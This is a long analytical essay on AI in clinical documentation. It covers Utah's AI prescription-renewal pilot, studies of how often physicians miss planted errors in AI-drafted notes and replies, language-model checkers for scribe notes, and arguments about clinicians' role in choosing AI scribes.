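In the extreme case, a prescription takes effect before any clinician has approved it. Utah is preparing for this with a pilot run by the company Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions. Patients request a renewal online, and the software reviews their prescription history and asks them clinical questions. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injectables. The software is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

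State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived those requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state also agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company involved.

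Doctors have so far remained involved in Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah, although early press reports described the system as working without them. Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) states that in phase one a licensed physician reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In phase two, which can begin only after the system has proved consistently safe, a clinician reviews each prescription soon after the software issues it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, written after the state published five months of results in May 2026, reports that the pilot was still in phase one.

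TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, or between six and seven of every 100 requests, they wanted more information, such as lab results. In phase one the physician can get that information before the prescription is sent, but in phase two the prescription would already be at the pharmacy. The reviewing physicians work with Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review.

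A renewal is simpler than an order from a live visit because a clinician has already chosen the drug and dose, so the software doesn't have to infer what anyone meant. It still has to assess whether the old decision is right, which depends on the fourth question in the check. In a memorandum of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. A patient can usually list her tablets but may not know that her kidney function has fallen since the last prescription.

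Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient. In *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave Straight Arrow News the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash when asking for a renewal. Someone then has to work out whether the drug is causing it. The state responds that the software refers doubtful cases to a physician, and physicians found 31% of its referrals overly cautious. This is reassuring about the cases it referred, but the harder ones are those it did not flag as doubtful.

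In phase two, as with a verbal order, the signature would come after the action. But a clinician decides on a verbal order before anyone carries it out, while in phase two the patient may already have the tablets when a clinician first considers the renewal.

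## How often clinicians catch the errors, and what helps

A clinician's review of an AI draft protects the patient only if the clinician notices the errors. In experiments where researchers planted errors in AI output, physicians missed many of them. None of these experiments reproduces a doctor checking the note from her own visit, so they give only a rough idea of how many errors she would catch.

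### Why fluent text is hard to check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. Even a diligent doctor with no unusual faith in computers can develop it. If he has found nearly all of an AI scribe's drafts acceptable for months, he has good reason to expect the same of the next one, and he will probably read it faster.

Working conditions may make this worse. Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the registry entry for a trial with 44 physicians, lists time pressure, fatigue on long shifts, financial incentives to work fast, and diffusion of responsibility, in which people check less carefully because they feel that someone or something else shares the job. These were reasons for running the trial, which didn't test them separately. A physician at NYU Langone said in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone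 is combating ‘automation bias’* that busy people copy and paste because it is easy, without realising what an error or two could lead to.

A language model's mistakes read as smoothly as the rest of the note, so the reader can't tell from the text which statements need checking and has to compare each one with a source outside the note.

Dangerous errors are also much rarer than trivial ones, which makes it hard to keep reading carefully. Suppose one draft in a hundred contains a mistake that could injure the patient. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day would see about one such draft in a five-day week, and the other 99 checks would turn up nothing serious.

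The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians miss more omissions than wrong statements. One would expect them to miss more omissions, because a wrong dose on the page prompts the doctor to compare it with what he prescribed, but he has to recall a missing allergy unaided.

### Replies to patients with planted errors

The closest test of ordinary review, published by Biro and colleagues in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, used AI-drafted replies to patients. It is separate from the same group's audit of two commercial scribes. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors before the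 replies were "sent".

On average, the 20 physicians missed 66.6% of the four flawed drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each flawed draft, and only one dealt with all four. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the AI drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without changing a word. Since they missed about 67%, roughly a quarter of the time they must have edited a flawed draft and still left the error in. An edited draft is therefore weak evidence that the clinician checked the facts.

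The simulation was small, and nobody's health depended on the replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians in several live trials used only 12% to 36% of the drafts they were offered. In one of those trials, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. An error in a discarded draft harms nobody, so the simulation may overstate how many errors reach patients.

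The errors that clinicians miss can be serious. In a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, also covered by Hu and colleagues, about 7% of the AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Even the mistakes that physicians catch take time to correct. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) makes this point about a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians.

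Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians in Biro's simulation caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. This doesn't fit the expectation that omissions are harder to see. Having the patient's question on the screen may have helped physicians notice when the draft hadn't answered it. A visit note has no list of questions beside it. The simulation also had only four flawed drafts, too few to show whether omissions are harder to catch.

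Fox and colleagues ran no human test of their own but collected published results from other tasks:

| What people checked | What they had to go on | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| AI replies to patients | The patient's message and the draft | A quarter to a third |
| Clinical text with omissions | The source document alongside | 50.4% |
| Radiology text with missing words | Gaps visible in the text itself | 42% to 92%, depending on the radiologist |

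The tasks are too different for a fair ranking, but clinicians found only half of the omissions even when they had the source document. A doctor who checks her own note remembers the visit, which should help her, but she may have only a minute to check it while a patient waits.

### Wrong advice and trained physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects physicians from bad AI advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual reference sources.

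Half of the physicians received recommendations without planted errors. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six. Three physicians who didn't know who was in which group then scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and in 76.1% of cases with flawed advice.

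The errors probably lowered scores in the three flawed cases by more than the average drop across all cases. If they had no effect on the other cases, the loss in those three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some in the flawed-advice group may never have seen an error. The physicians also had more than 12 minutes per case, far longer than most doctors can spend checking a note.

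Wrong information from any source might have had much the same effect. A physician may also do worse after reading a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter, which wouldn't be automation bias. Qazi's team compared right and wrong advice that all came from ChatGPT, so their trial can't show how much of the loss was due to trusting a machine.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could give physicians identically worded recommendations labeled as coming from either an AI or a senior colleague. Under each label, one group would see correct advice and another would see wrong advice. If wrong advice lowered scores equally under both labels, the problem would be wrong information in general. If it lowered them more under the AI label, the extra drop would be automation bias in the strict sense. A fifth group, given no advice, would show whether wrong advice makes physicians perform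 worse than they would alone.

Such a trial would need about four times as many physicians as the first, or 176, not counting the fifth group, to measure the difference between the two labels as precisely as the first trial measured its main effect. If the AI label accounted for only half of the loss, the trial would need about 700 physicians to have the same chance of detecting it. Letting each physician see both labels would reduce these numbers.

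Which remedy is likely to work depends on which explanation is right. If physicians trust machines too much, telling them how often the machine is wrong should help. If any plausible suggestion misleads them, whatever its source, it is better to have them write down their own view before they see the draft, as in the review procedure for notes.

### A warning and a traffic light

The same team tested a remedy in a second trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, and this time both groups could see the flawed recommendations.

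One group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, so that they would know roughly how far to trust it. For this second group, each recommendation also came with a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour signal, which the researchers calculated by averaging ratings from three language models from different families.

The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the aid probably helped, but the true benefit may be small. The two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and made different comparisons, so this result does not show that the aid recovered half of the 14 points lost in the first trial.

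The researchers tested the warning and the rating together, so it is unclear which helped. The overall score also doesn't show whether physicians became more suspicious of the wrong recommendations or more willing to accept the right ones. Either change would raise the score, but only the first would help a clinician who signs AI drafts too easily.

The full gain may not carry over to notes. A written case contains the facts a model needs to judge a diagnosis, but to judge a note the model also needs the transcript, and it may still miss what the note leaves out. Half of the recommendations in the trial were seriously wrong, so there were many serious errors for the colours to flag. In a clinic, most warnings might concern trivial points, and a doctor who sees twenty ratings a day may soon stop looking at them.

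The warning about general accuracy would also be hard to write, because the same scribe can have errors in a quarter of its notes or in nearly all of them, depending on how strictly the reviewers judge. A buyer would need a figure for serious errors, measured on the current version of the product. The case-specific rating seems more promising for notes, if it points to a particular line, such as a dose, instead of marking the whole note amber.

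### Links to the transcript

Some scribes link each sentence in the note to the passage of the conversation it came from. Doctors can then check a doubtful sentence much more quickly, because they don't have to search a fifteen-minute conversation. The links should work best against fabrications, which have no genuine source, and against distorted details. For the patient who said she could try to eat more meat, a link from "vegetarian" to her words would let the doctor see the mistake immediately.

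The doctor still has to open the link and read the passage. If she takes the link itself as proof, it may make a wrong sentence more convincing. The transcript can be wrong too. If speech recognition replaced one drug's name with another's, the note and the transcript will match, and only the audio can show the error.

Links from the note don't help with omissions, since a missing sentence has no link. A vendor could also highlight the parts of the conversation that the note doesn't use. Much of that would be small talk, but a list limited to allergies, drugs, symptoms and instructions might be useful. The 50.4% detection rate with the source document alongside suggests that access to the source isn't enough.

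### A second AI as checker

A hospital can also have a second language model compare the transcript with the note and report problems. Fox and colleagues tested how well such checkers work. They verified notes against a list of facts from the transcript, then made copies with one error each. In 293 copies a fact was missing, and in 202 a statement was added or changed.

The researchers first tried eight simple checker designs, which differed in whether the model had to look for omissions, whether it gave a score or a verdict, and how many times it ran. When shown a flawed note and the correct version, the checkers ranked them correctly 79% to 94% of the time if the error was an added or changed statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time if it was an omission. Guessing would achieve 50%.

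A hospital has only one version of each note, so the practical test is how often the checker flags flawed notes compared with good ones. The two designs that flagged the most omissions caught 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 32% of the good ones. Asking several times, rewording the question and using software to optimise the wording did not solve the problem.

What helped was to change the task. Instead of asking whether anything was missing, the better methods first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. This resembles the doctor's short list made before opening the draft. The researchers did it in two ways, and both work better on their constructed notes than on real ones:

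| | Several steps, with a list of facts graded by importance | One longer call to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Good notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the clinician sees | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |
| Flagged on notes from commercial scribes, with an omission | 51.7% | 85.1% |
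| Flagged on notes from commercial scribes, without a verified error | 22.4% | 44.2% |

When the team applied the same settings to 261 notes from its earlier census of three scribes (last two rows), both detection and false alarms rose. After the researchers reset the cheaper method's threshold for these notes, the method caught 32.2% of notes with an omission and flagged 5.2% of notes without a verified error.

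If three of a doctor's 20 notes in a day contained an omission, about the rate in the census, the checker would raise about ten flags at the original threshold, of which two or three would be right. At the new threshold, it would raise about two, one right and one wrong. That is a tolerable number, but she would get no warning about the other two notes with an omission. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions, because the census counted an error only if it was hard to dispute.

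Even the better methods nearly always failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. The multi-step method caught none of 57 such cases, and the single call caught four. Such a note could still mislead a pharmacist who looks only at the allergy section. The multi-step method was also poor at spotting invented statements, because it works from a list of facts that should be in the note. To catch those as well, a hospital would need a second checker.

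One of the checkers that did badly on omissions came from Composo, the researchers' own company. No clinician from outside the team judged the checkers' output. A physician among the authors reviewed ten notes on which the multi-step method and the best simple checker disagreed. Without knowing which result came from which, the physician judged the multi-step method correct every time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it rests on ten notes and one author's judgment.

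A checker that relies on the patient's chart could also miss errors when the chart is incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes tests outside medicine in which language models checked whether cited documents were still in force. When the official record lacked some replacements, the models caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they did without the record, usually without comment. After a warning that the record might be incomplete, three of the four models regained most of the lost accuracy in catching outdated citations, but the false alarms they had raised without the record also returned. By analogy, a checker might accept a note that omits an allergy because the chart's allergy list is empty too.

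The doctor's reaction to unflagged notes matters as much as the checker's accuracy. Suppose a doctor would catch half of the notes with an omission on her own, and the checker flags 32.2% of them. If she corrects every flagged note and still catches half of the rest, the total rises to 66%. But if the lack of a flag reassures her and she catches only about a quarter of the rest, the total falls back to 50%, the same as without the checker. Hospitals should therefore test the doctor and the checker together, which Fox and colleagues didn't do.

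### What training can be expected to do

Training alone is not enough, because the physicians in Qazi's first trial had 20 hours of it and still did worse with flawed advice. Training may still help, but neither that trial nor the follow-up included untrained physicians for comparison.

Practice on the product clinicians use may be more useful than general lessons about language models. A clinician who has seen the local scribe record a drug as prescribed when it was only discussed knows to check for that error. The training would need updating when the vendor changes the model. Researchers could test it fairly by randomly assigning clinicians to receive it or not, then counting how many planted errors each group removed from notes. Requiring clinicians to tick a box confirming their review is no substitute, because they can tick it without having found any errors.

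### How many flawed notes still get signed

The number of flawed notes that a clinician signs depends on the number of drafts, the share with an error and the detection rate, which is the share of errors that review catches:

*flawed notes signed = drafts × share flawed × (1 − detection rate)*

If a clinician reviews 20 drafts a day, about six will be flawed at the census's rate of 31.3%. If review catches two thirds of those, the clinician still signs about two flawed drafts. Two thirds is an assumption, and a generous one compared with Biro's simulation, where physicians caught one third. The table varies both inputs. All its detection rates are assumptions, because nobody has measured how often clinicians catch errors in their own AI-drafted notes in practice.

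| Share of drafts flawed | Flawed drafts out of 20 | Signed if review catches a third | Half | Two thirds | Nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (an imagined better product) | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 24.8% (census, without identity and date errors) | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 31.3% (census, all errors) | 6.3 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 42.3% (the worst scribe in the census) | 8.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

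The calculation treats each flawed note as having one error. In the census, flawed notes had about 1.5 errors on average, and the clinician has to catch all the errors in a note to sign a correct one. If half of the flawed notes had one error and half had two, and the clinician had a two-thirds chance of catching each error, she would sign nearly three flawed notes a day instead of two.

For a clinician with 20 visits a week, closer to the average in Rotenstein's study, these are weekly figures. Many of the errors would be harmless, and notes that people write themselves contain errors too. When Fox and colleagues used language models to check 98 clinician-written notes from public collections against their transcripts, the models flagged at least one material discrepancy in every note. The models applied a strict standard and no human confirmed their findings, but counting every flawed note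 in the table as extra harm from AI would clearly be wrong.

Using a more accurate scribe can reduce the number of flawed notes signed as much as a large improvement in review. If a clinician catches one third of flawed drafts, switching from a scribe with errors in 31.3% of its notes to one with errors in 10% would cut the flawed notes signed from 4.2 to 1.3 a day. To get the same reduction with the first scribe, the clinician would have to catch 79% of flawed drafts, more than twice the share that physicians caught in Biro's simulation.

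## Why clinicians should help choose the tools, and the objections

If a more accurate AI scribe can prevent as many errors as reviewing notes much more carefully, clinicians have good reason to care which scribe their hospital buys. Few American doctors seem to choose it themselves.

### Who decides now

The best national figures concern predictive AI, software that calculates risks such as a patient's chance of returning to hospital. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports who was accountable for evaluating it at the hospitals that used it. In 2024, 66% of these hospitals named a special committee or task force, 60% department leaders, 55% a senior executive and 41% IT staff. Many department leaders are doctors, so clinicians probably have some part in the evaluation. But the figures don't show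 who sits on the committees, and a department can evaluate a tool that somebody else chose.

In *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science*, Idnay, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed leaders of 36 American medical research institutions about generative AI, the kind that drafts notes. Senior leaders took part in decisions about it at 94.4% of the institutions, more than any other group, and IT staff, researchers and physicians came next. Committees drawn from several departments led the process at 80.6%, and clinical leaders did so at half (respondents could give more than one answer), but 61.1% described their decision-making as top-down. Physicians at these institutions therefore often take part, but it is unclear whether they have a vote or how many of them still see patients. Ordinary hospitals may have fewer committees than research centres.

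In early 2026, the American Medical Association, which campaigns for a larger role for doctors, found that 85% of the doctors it surveyed wanted to be consulted or responsible when their practice adopts AI. This widely quoted figure combines 55% who want to be consulted with 30% who want responsibility for implementation, so most doctors aren't asking to run the process.

Doctors appear to have much less influence than they want. Fierce Healthcare's *Most doctors are deep into AI adoption but dissatisfied with employers' approach* describes an October 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians by Offcall, a company that publishes information on doctors' pay. Only 10% reported any real control over AI decisions, and most of those worked in private practice, while 71% reported little or no influence. Today's Hospitalist's *Physicians like AI—but not the tech their practices are using* overstates this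 result by saying that 71% had no input at all. In the same survey, 35% said their employer considered their opinion without giving them direct influence, and some of these doctors must be among the 71%, because the percentages would otherwise total more than 100%.

The 10% isn't a reliable national figure either. The questionnaire, Offcall's *What Doctors Really Feel About AI in Medicine* (2025), opens with the statement that AI tools are "imposed on us" and offers a prize for completing and sharing it. In a newsletter, *What Do Physicians Really Think About AI?* (2025), Offcall thanks its own subscribers and users for filling it in. Doctors annoyed with their employers had more reason to respond. The respondents also seem unusually keen on AI, since only 3% said they never used it, while 19% of the American Medical Association's respondents a few months later reported no use in their practice.

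The 85% includes doctors who would be content with a consultation, so it is fairer to compare it with the 45% in Offcall's survey whose employer at least considered their opinion than with the 10% who have control. For responsibility or control, 30% want it and 10% have it. Both gaps are large, but they are rough because the samples differ.

Companies that sell AI to hospitals have published similar surveys. Wolters Kluwer found that 9% of healthcare providers had helped to write or review their organisation's AI policy, compared with 30% of administrators. Pennic (2026), in *Carta Healthcare Survey*, reports that 81% of hospital IT executives called clinicians' involvement in designing and deploying AI mostly or vitally important. The article's headline attributes to them the much stronger claim that clinicians "must control AI". Carta sells a service that combines AI with clinical staff,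 and the article gives no sample size. It also reports that 77% of the executives said they saw better results when AI worked alongside clinicians, but this is their impression, not a measurement. Surveys of what people think about involvement can't show whether it leads to better tools.

### Would clinicians choose better tools?

The main practical argument for involving clinicians is that they know which errors matter. Suppose a hospital tests two AI scribes on 100 visits each. Scribe A makes errors in 12 notes, all by including irrelevant small talk. Scribe B makes errors in six, but three leave out a drug allergy. A manager who only counts errors would buy B, but a doctor or pharmacist would probably buy A.

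Which errors are serious also depends on the specialty. University of Edinburgh researchers reviewed 27 articles on AI scribes, only 13 of them empirical, and wrote that notes produced without regard to specialty can disrupt work if a hospital hasn't tested them locally (Medical Economics, 2026). A manager might not know that a hand surgeon needs a measurement for each finger.

A clinician who knows which errors matter may still fail to notice them, as the physicians in Biro's simulation often did. So a doctor who has used an AI scribe for a month can't reliably say how often it is wrong. It makes more sense for clinicians to decide which errors are serious and for someone else to count them by checking the notes against recordings.

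Advocates also point to successful projects. In *Why doctors should be at the heart of AI clinical workflows* (Lubell, 2026), David Rhew of Microsoft described a heart rehabilitation programme at Kaiser Permanente that only 40% of patients completed. Its physicians explained that patients had trouble with transport, jobs and family duties. Kaiser then offered the programme at home, using wearable devices and phones, and completion rose to 80%. The doctors evidently understood the problem, but they were helping to design a service, not choosing between products. Microsoft also sells an AI scribe, and Rhew did not compare the programme with one designed without doctors.

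Another argument is that people who answer for a draft should have a say in its quality. This is mainly a point about fairness, and a good one as long as the signer carries most of the liability, but it doesn't show that the signer would choose well. Many people answer for work they do with equipment they didn't choose. An airline pilot, for example, doesn't choose the aircraft but can refuse to fly one that seems unsafe. By the same reasoning, a doctor has a strong claim to refuse an AI scribe for her own patients and a weaker claim to decide what her colleagues use.

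The third argument is that clinicians won't use tools chosen without them, or will turn to tools their employer hasn't approved. Some evidence suggests that poor fit makes clinicians reluctant to use a tool. In *Organization-wide adoption of computerized provider order entry systems*, a study of software for entering orders, three quarters of physicians and half of nurses found the system unsuited to their professional practice, and the researchers considered this an important reason for the clinicians' reluctance to use it. *Electronic Health Record Usability, Satisfaction, and Burnout for Family Physicians* found that physicians whose record system fitted their way of working were 11 percentage points more likely to be very satisfied with it. Neither result shows that clinicians would have picked a system that fitted better.

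The evidence on unapproved tools is weaker still. A doctor who pastes a patient's history into a public chatbot may be sending it to a company that has no agreement with the hospital to protect it, and the hospital can't audit the result. In the American Medical Association's survey, 71% of doctors were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy with tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for the institution's own tools. But being left out of the choice of tools may not be why doctors use unapproved ones. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 26% of providers who used unapproved AI gave curiosity and experimentation as the reason. One doctor told Offcall that their employer was adopting AI far too slowly and added, "Meanwhile, I'm using ChatGPT and OpenEvidence on my own." A long consultation with clinicians could add to that delay.

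### The electronic-records precedent

Advocates often warn that AI could repeat what happened with electronic health records. In 2008 only 10% to 30% of office doctors in the United States and Canada used them consistently, according to HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers. The HITECH Act of 2009 paid American doctors and hospitals to adopt them and later penalised those who didn't use them as the government required. By 2017, 86% of office-based physicians and 96% of hospitals had adopted electronic records.

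Many clinicians came to resent the electronic record systems adopted under HITECH. Graham Walker, a physician and co-founder of Offcall, said on a podcast that companies had designed the systems to meet regulatory requirements, not to suit nurses, pharmacists or doctors. He fears that AI "will get adopted to us, not with us". Poon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also use the adoption of electronic records under HITECH as a guide to adopting AI.

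But several things went wrong with electronic records at once. Even Walker blames the criteria in the law, which a doctor on a hospital's purchasing committee couldn't have changed. CEPR, an American think tank, points out that the laws promoting electronic records gave no guidelines for testing or monitoring them. Digital Health Insights reports the view that billing made the records worse because clinicians began writing notes to justify payment instead of to help their colleagues. If either explanation is right, hospitals with more doctors on their purchasing committees might have bought slightly better systems and still heard much the same complaints.

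In autumn 2002, before the Act, Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, introduced an electronic record system. By January 2003 its doctors had forced the hospital to withdraw it. King, in *Top five biggest healthcare IT blunders*, lists the system's problems as cumbersome processes, rigid screens that couldn't handle many accepted orders, and too many alerts. King concludes that hospitals should involve physicians early. But Cedars-Sinai had built the system itself, so this was a failure of design and testing, and a committee choosing between finished products would face a different task.

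*Assessing the Impact on Electronic Health Record Burden After Five Years* followed a Canadian mental health organisation that spent five years involving physicians in improving its record system. At the start, 51 of 208 respondents (25%) reported burnout, and at the end 33 of 128 (26%) did. Burnout has many other causes and the study had no comparison group, so burnout might have risen without the programme. Still, the result does not support the claim that involving doctors reduces burnout.

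The analogy with electronic records is weaker still because the government had to pay doctors to adopt those records, whereas many doctors want AI scribes. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, observe that adoption has run well ahead of robust evidence on safety, partly because the tools address a real burden for clinicians. So the risk with scribes may be almost the opposite one, that clinicians like a product whose errors nobody has counted.

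### What a direct test would look like

There seems to be no study comparing the results of tools chosen by clinicians and tools chosen by administrators. A large health system could run one by randomly dividing its clinics into two groups, letting a panel of clinicians choose the AI scribe for one group and managers choose it for the other, and counting the serious errors in each group's signed notes.

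The two sides might well choose the same product, because three products dominate the hospitals that use Epic. That would suggest that who chooses matters less than advocates think, at least for the large products. Until somebody runs such a study, the case for involving clinicians rests on plausible reasoning, opinion surveys and an analogy. That is enough to justify giving them a say, which takes fairly few resources, but it doesn't show that a hospital would get better notes.

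### Objections and replies

Clinicians may care more about relief from typing than about accuracy. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a Lancet Digital Health review of 52 studies of AI scribes, only four of them randomised trials. Clinicians' satisfaction was consistently high, but formal accuracy checks were rare and usually found substantial errors. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, assessed safety by having clinicians audit their own notes and report problems. The clinicians considered the scribe safe as long as they examined each note, but a clinician who misses an error while signing may miss it again in the audit.

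Satisfied users tolerate errors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 55% of 141 British general practitioners who used a scribe rated its notes better than standard ones, while 32% said that it made errors often or always. Both can be true, since ordinary notes have errors too. Similarly, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro mention a test of AI-drafted pre-anaesthesia assessments in which experts rated most drafts positively but judged that about one in six would harm clinical decisions. A short demonstration makes the problem worse, because it mostly shows how well the software writes. *An evaluation framework for ambient digital scribing tools in clinical applications* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found strengths in fluency and clarity, but weaknesses in factual accuracy and in capturing new medications.

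However, the Lancet Digital Health review doesn't show that clinicians would choose a pleasant tool over an accurate one. Researchers and health systems chose to measure satisfaction, and administrators who rely on those surveys would also favor the pleasant tool. In an American Medical Association survey, 88% of physicians said validated safety and efficacy were important in helping them adopt AI, though they may still choose the tool that gets them home earlier. Whoever chooses the tool should get a separate count of serious errors and reject any product with too many, however popular it is.

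Clinicians also often lack expertise in security and contracts. More than a quarter of the physicians in the Association's survey had no AI training, and of those who had some, only 11% said they had "a lot". A doctor probably can't tell whether a vendor encrypts its recordings properly or whether a contract clause lets it reuse them. But the hospital's security and legal staff can exclude products that fail their checks, and clinicians can choose among the rest. IT leaders can also choose badly. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?*, several describe buying redundant or ineffective tools in the early AI boom. Muhammad Siddiqui, the chief information officer of Reid Health in Indiana, said his organisation pursued ideas that sounded interesting before it had fully defined the problem, which clinicians could have helped it do.

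Specialties want different things, and no single doctor can speak for all of them. TechTarget's *Survey*, an article on a poll of 3,151 Doximity members, reports that neurologists and gastroenterologists use AI the most. If a hospital's 30 voting clinicians include only two psychiatrists, the other 28 can choose a scribe that works badly in psychiatry. The disagreement is still useful to the hospital because it shows which departments the product suits. The hospital can buy the scribe for most departments and let psychiatry decline it or try another. It will lose some of the discount and have a second product to support, so an exception is worth making only where the scribe's notes are clearly worse.

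Some clinicians have financial ties to vendors. They may consult for a company, own shares in it or publish research with it, as several authors of studies on AI scribes do. A respected doctor's enthusiasm can sway a committee that doesn't know about these ties. The usual answer is to make everyone on the committee disclose their interests and to bar those with a stake in a bidder from voting. These rules should also cover executives, who can have the same conflicts.

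Finally, selection takes clinicians' time. A hospital doctor in Colorado told MDedge that he had probably spent 1,500 hours over a decade on committees for computerised orders. That averages 150 hours a year, more than four weeks of patient care at the median 35 hours a week in the Association's survey.

Choosing a scribe should take much less time. Suppose eight clinicians spend 20 hours each, a total of 160 hours, and pick a product whose drafts take ten seconds less to correct. If 100 doctors each sign 20 notes a week, they save about 5.6 hours a week in total and recover the time in 29 weeks. A practice with three doctors would need more than 18 years. So a large hospital can easily justify a proper selection process, while a small practice should rely on tests by others and spend a few hours trying the product on the kinds of visits it handles. The employer should pay for the time in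 both cases. Otherwise the work will be done by enthusiasts, who are the least likely to notice what is wrong with the product.

### Informed, consulted, a vote or a veto

Hospitals often say that clinicians are "involved", which can mean very different things.

| Degree | What clinicians can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Learn what is coming, when and why | They can't change the decision |
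| Consulted | Give their views before the decision | The buyers can ignore them |
| Vote | Decide together with others | Other members can outvote them |
| Veto | Stop a purchase | A few people can block a good product |

Some doctors aren't even told about new tools. "Tools just appear in the EHR [electronic health record] one day," one told Offcall. In *The Influence of Electronic Health Record Use on Physician Burnout*, clinicians who were satisfied with the communication about updates were less likely to see the record system as a cause of burnout. This may be because good communication alone helps, or because people who like the system complain less about everything to do with it.

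Most physicians in the Association's survey would settle for being consulted, but buyers can easily consult them after the real decision has been made. A useful consultation takes place while at least two products are still under consideration, and buyers should have to explain in writing why they rejected the clinicians' advice. A vote seems more appropriate for a tool whose drafts clinicians must sign every day. At least some voters should be people who will use the tool, because a chief medical officer who no longer sees patients won't have to correct its notes.

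A general veto would go too far, since any specialty could block a product that suits everyone else. It is easier to defend a narrow veto that lets the clinicians on the committee stop a purchase if a test has found errors they judge dangerous, such as missing allergies. They would have to show those errors to the rest of the committee, and the vendor could correct the product and submit it again. Security staff should have the same power over risks to patients' data. A hospital can write these powers into its purchasing rules or an agreement with its staff. Whatever the committee decides, individual clinicians should remain free to write their own notes.

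### Nurses, therapists, pharmacists and patients

Physicians can't speak for everyone who depends on the drafts. Idnay and colleagues found that nurses took part in decisions on generative AI significantly less often than researchers or IT staff. In the order-entry study, nurses gained more from the system than physicians did, while physicians found it closer to their professional values but harder to use, so a doctor is a poor substitute for a nurse on such a committee.

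Pharmacists see different mistakes because they compare prescriptions from many doctors and call about the ones that make no sense. They could quickly tell a committee which drug names the scribe is likely to confuse. Therapists can say whether a draft of a counselling session or physiotherapy visit is worth correcting. A hospital should give members of these professions a vote if they will use the scribe, and should at least consult them before buying it if they will only read the notes.

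Patients know things about the tools that staff can't see. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro cite a survey in which patients were generally open to an AI scribe, but a meaningful share said they might withhold sensitive information if a device was always listening. If a patient doesn't mention her drinking because of the microphone, a note that matches the recording will still mislead her doctor. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* (2026) warns that designers have paid little attention to patients' experiences, and that people already marginalised in health and social care could lose most.

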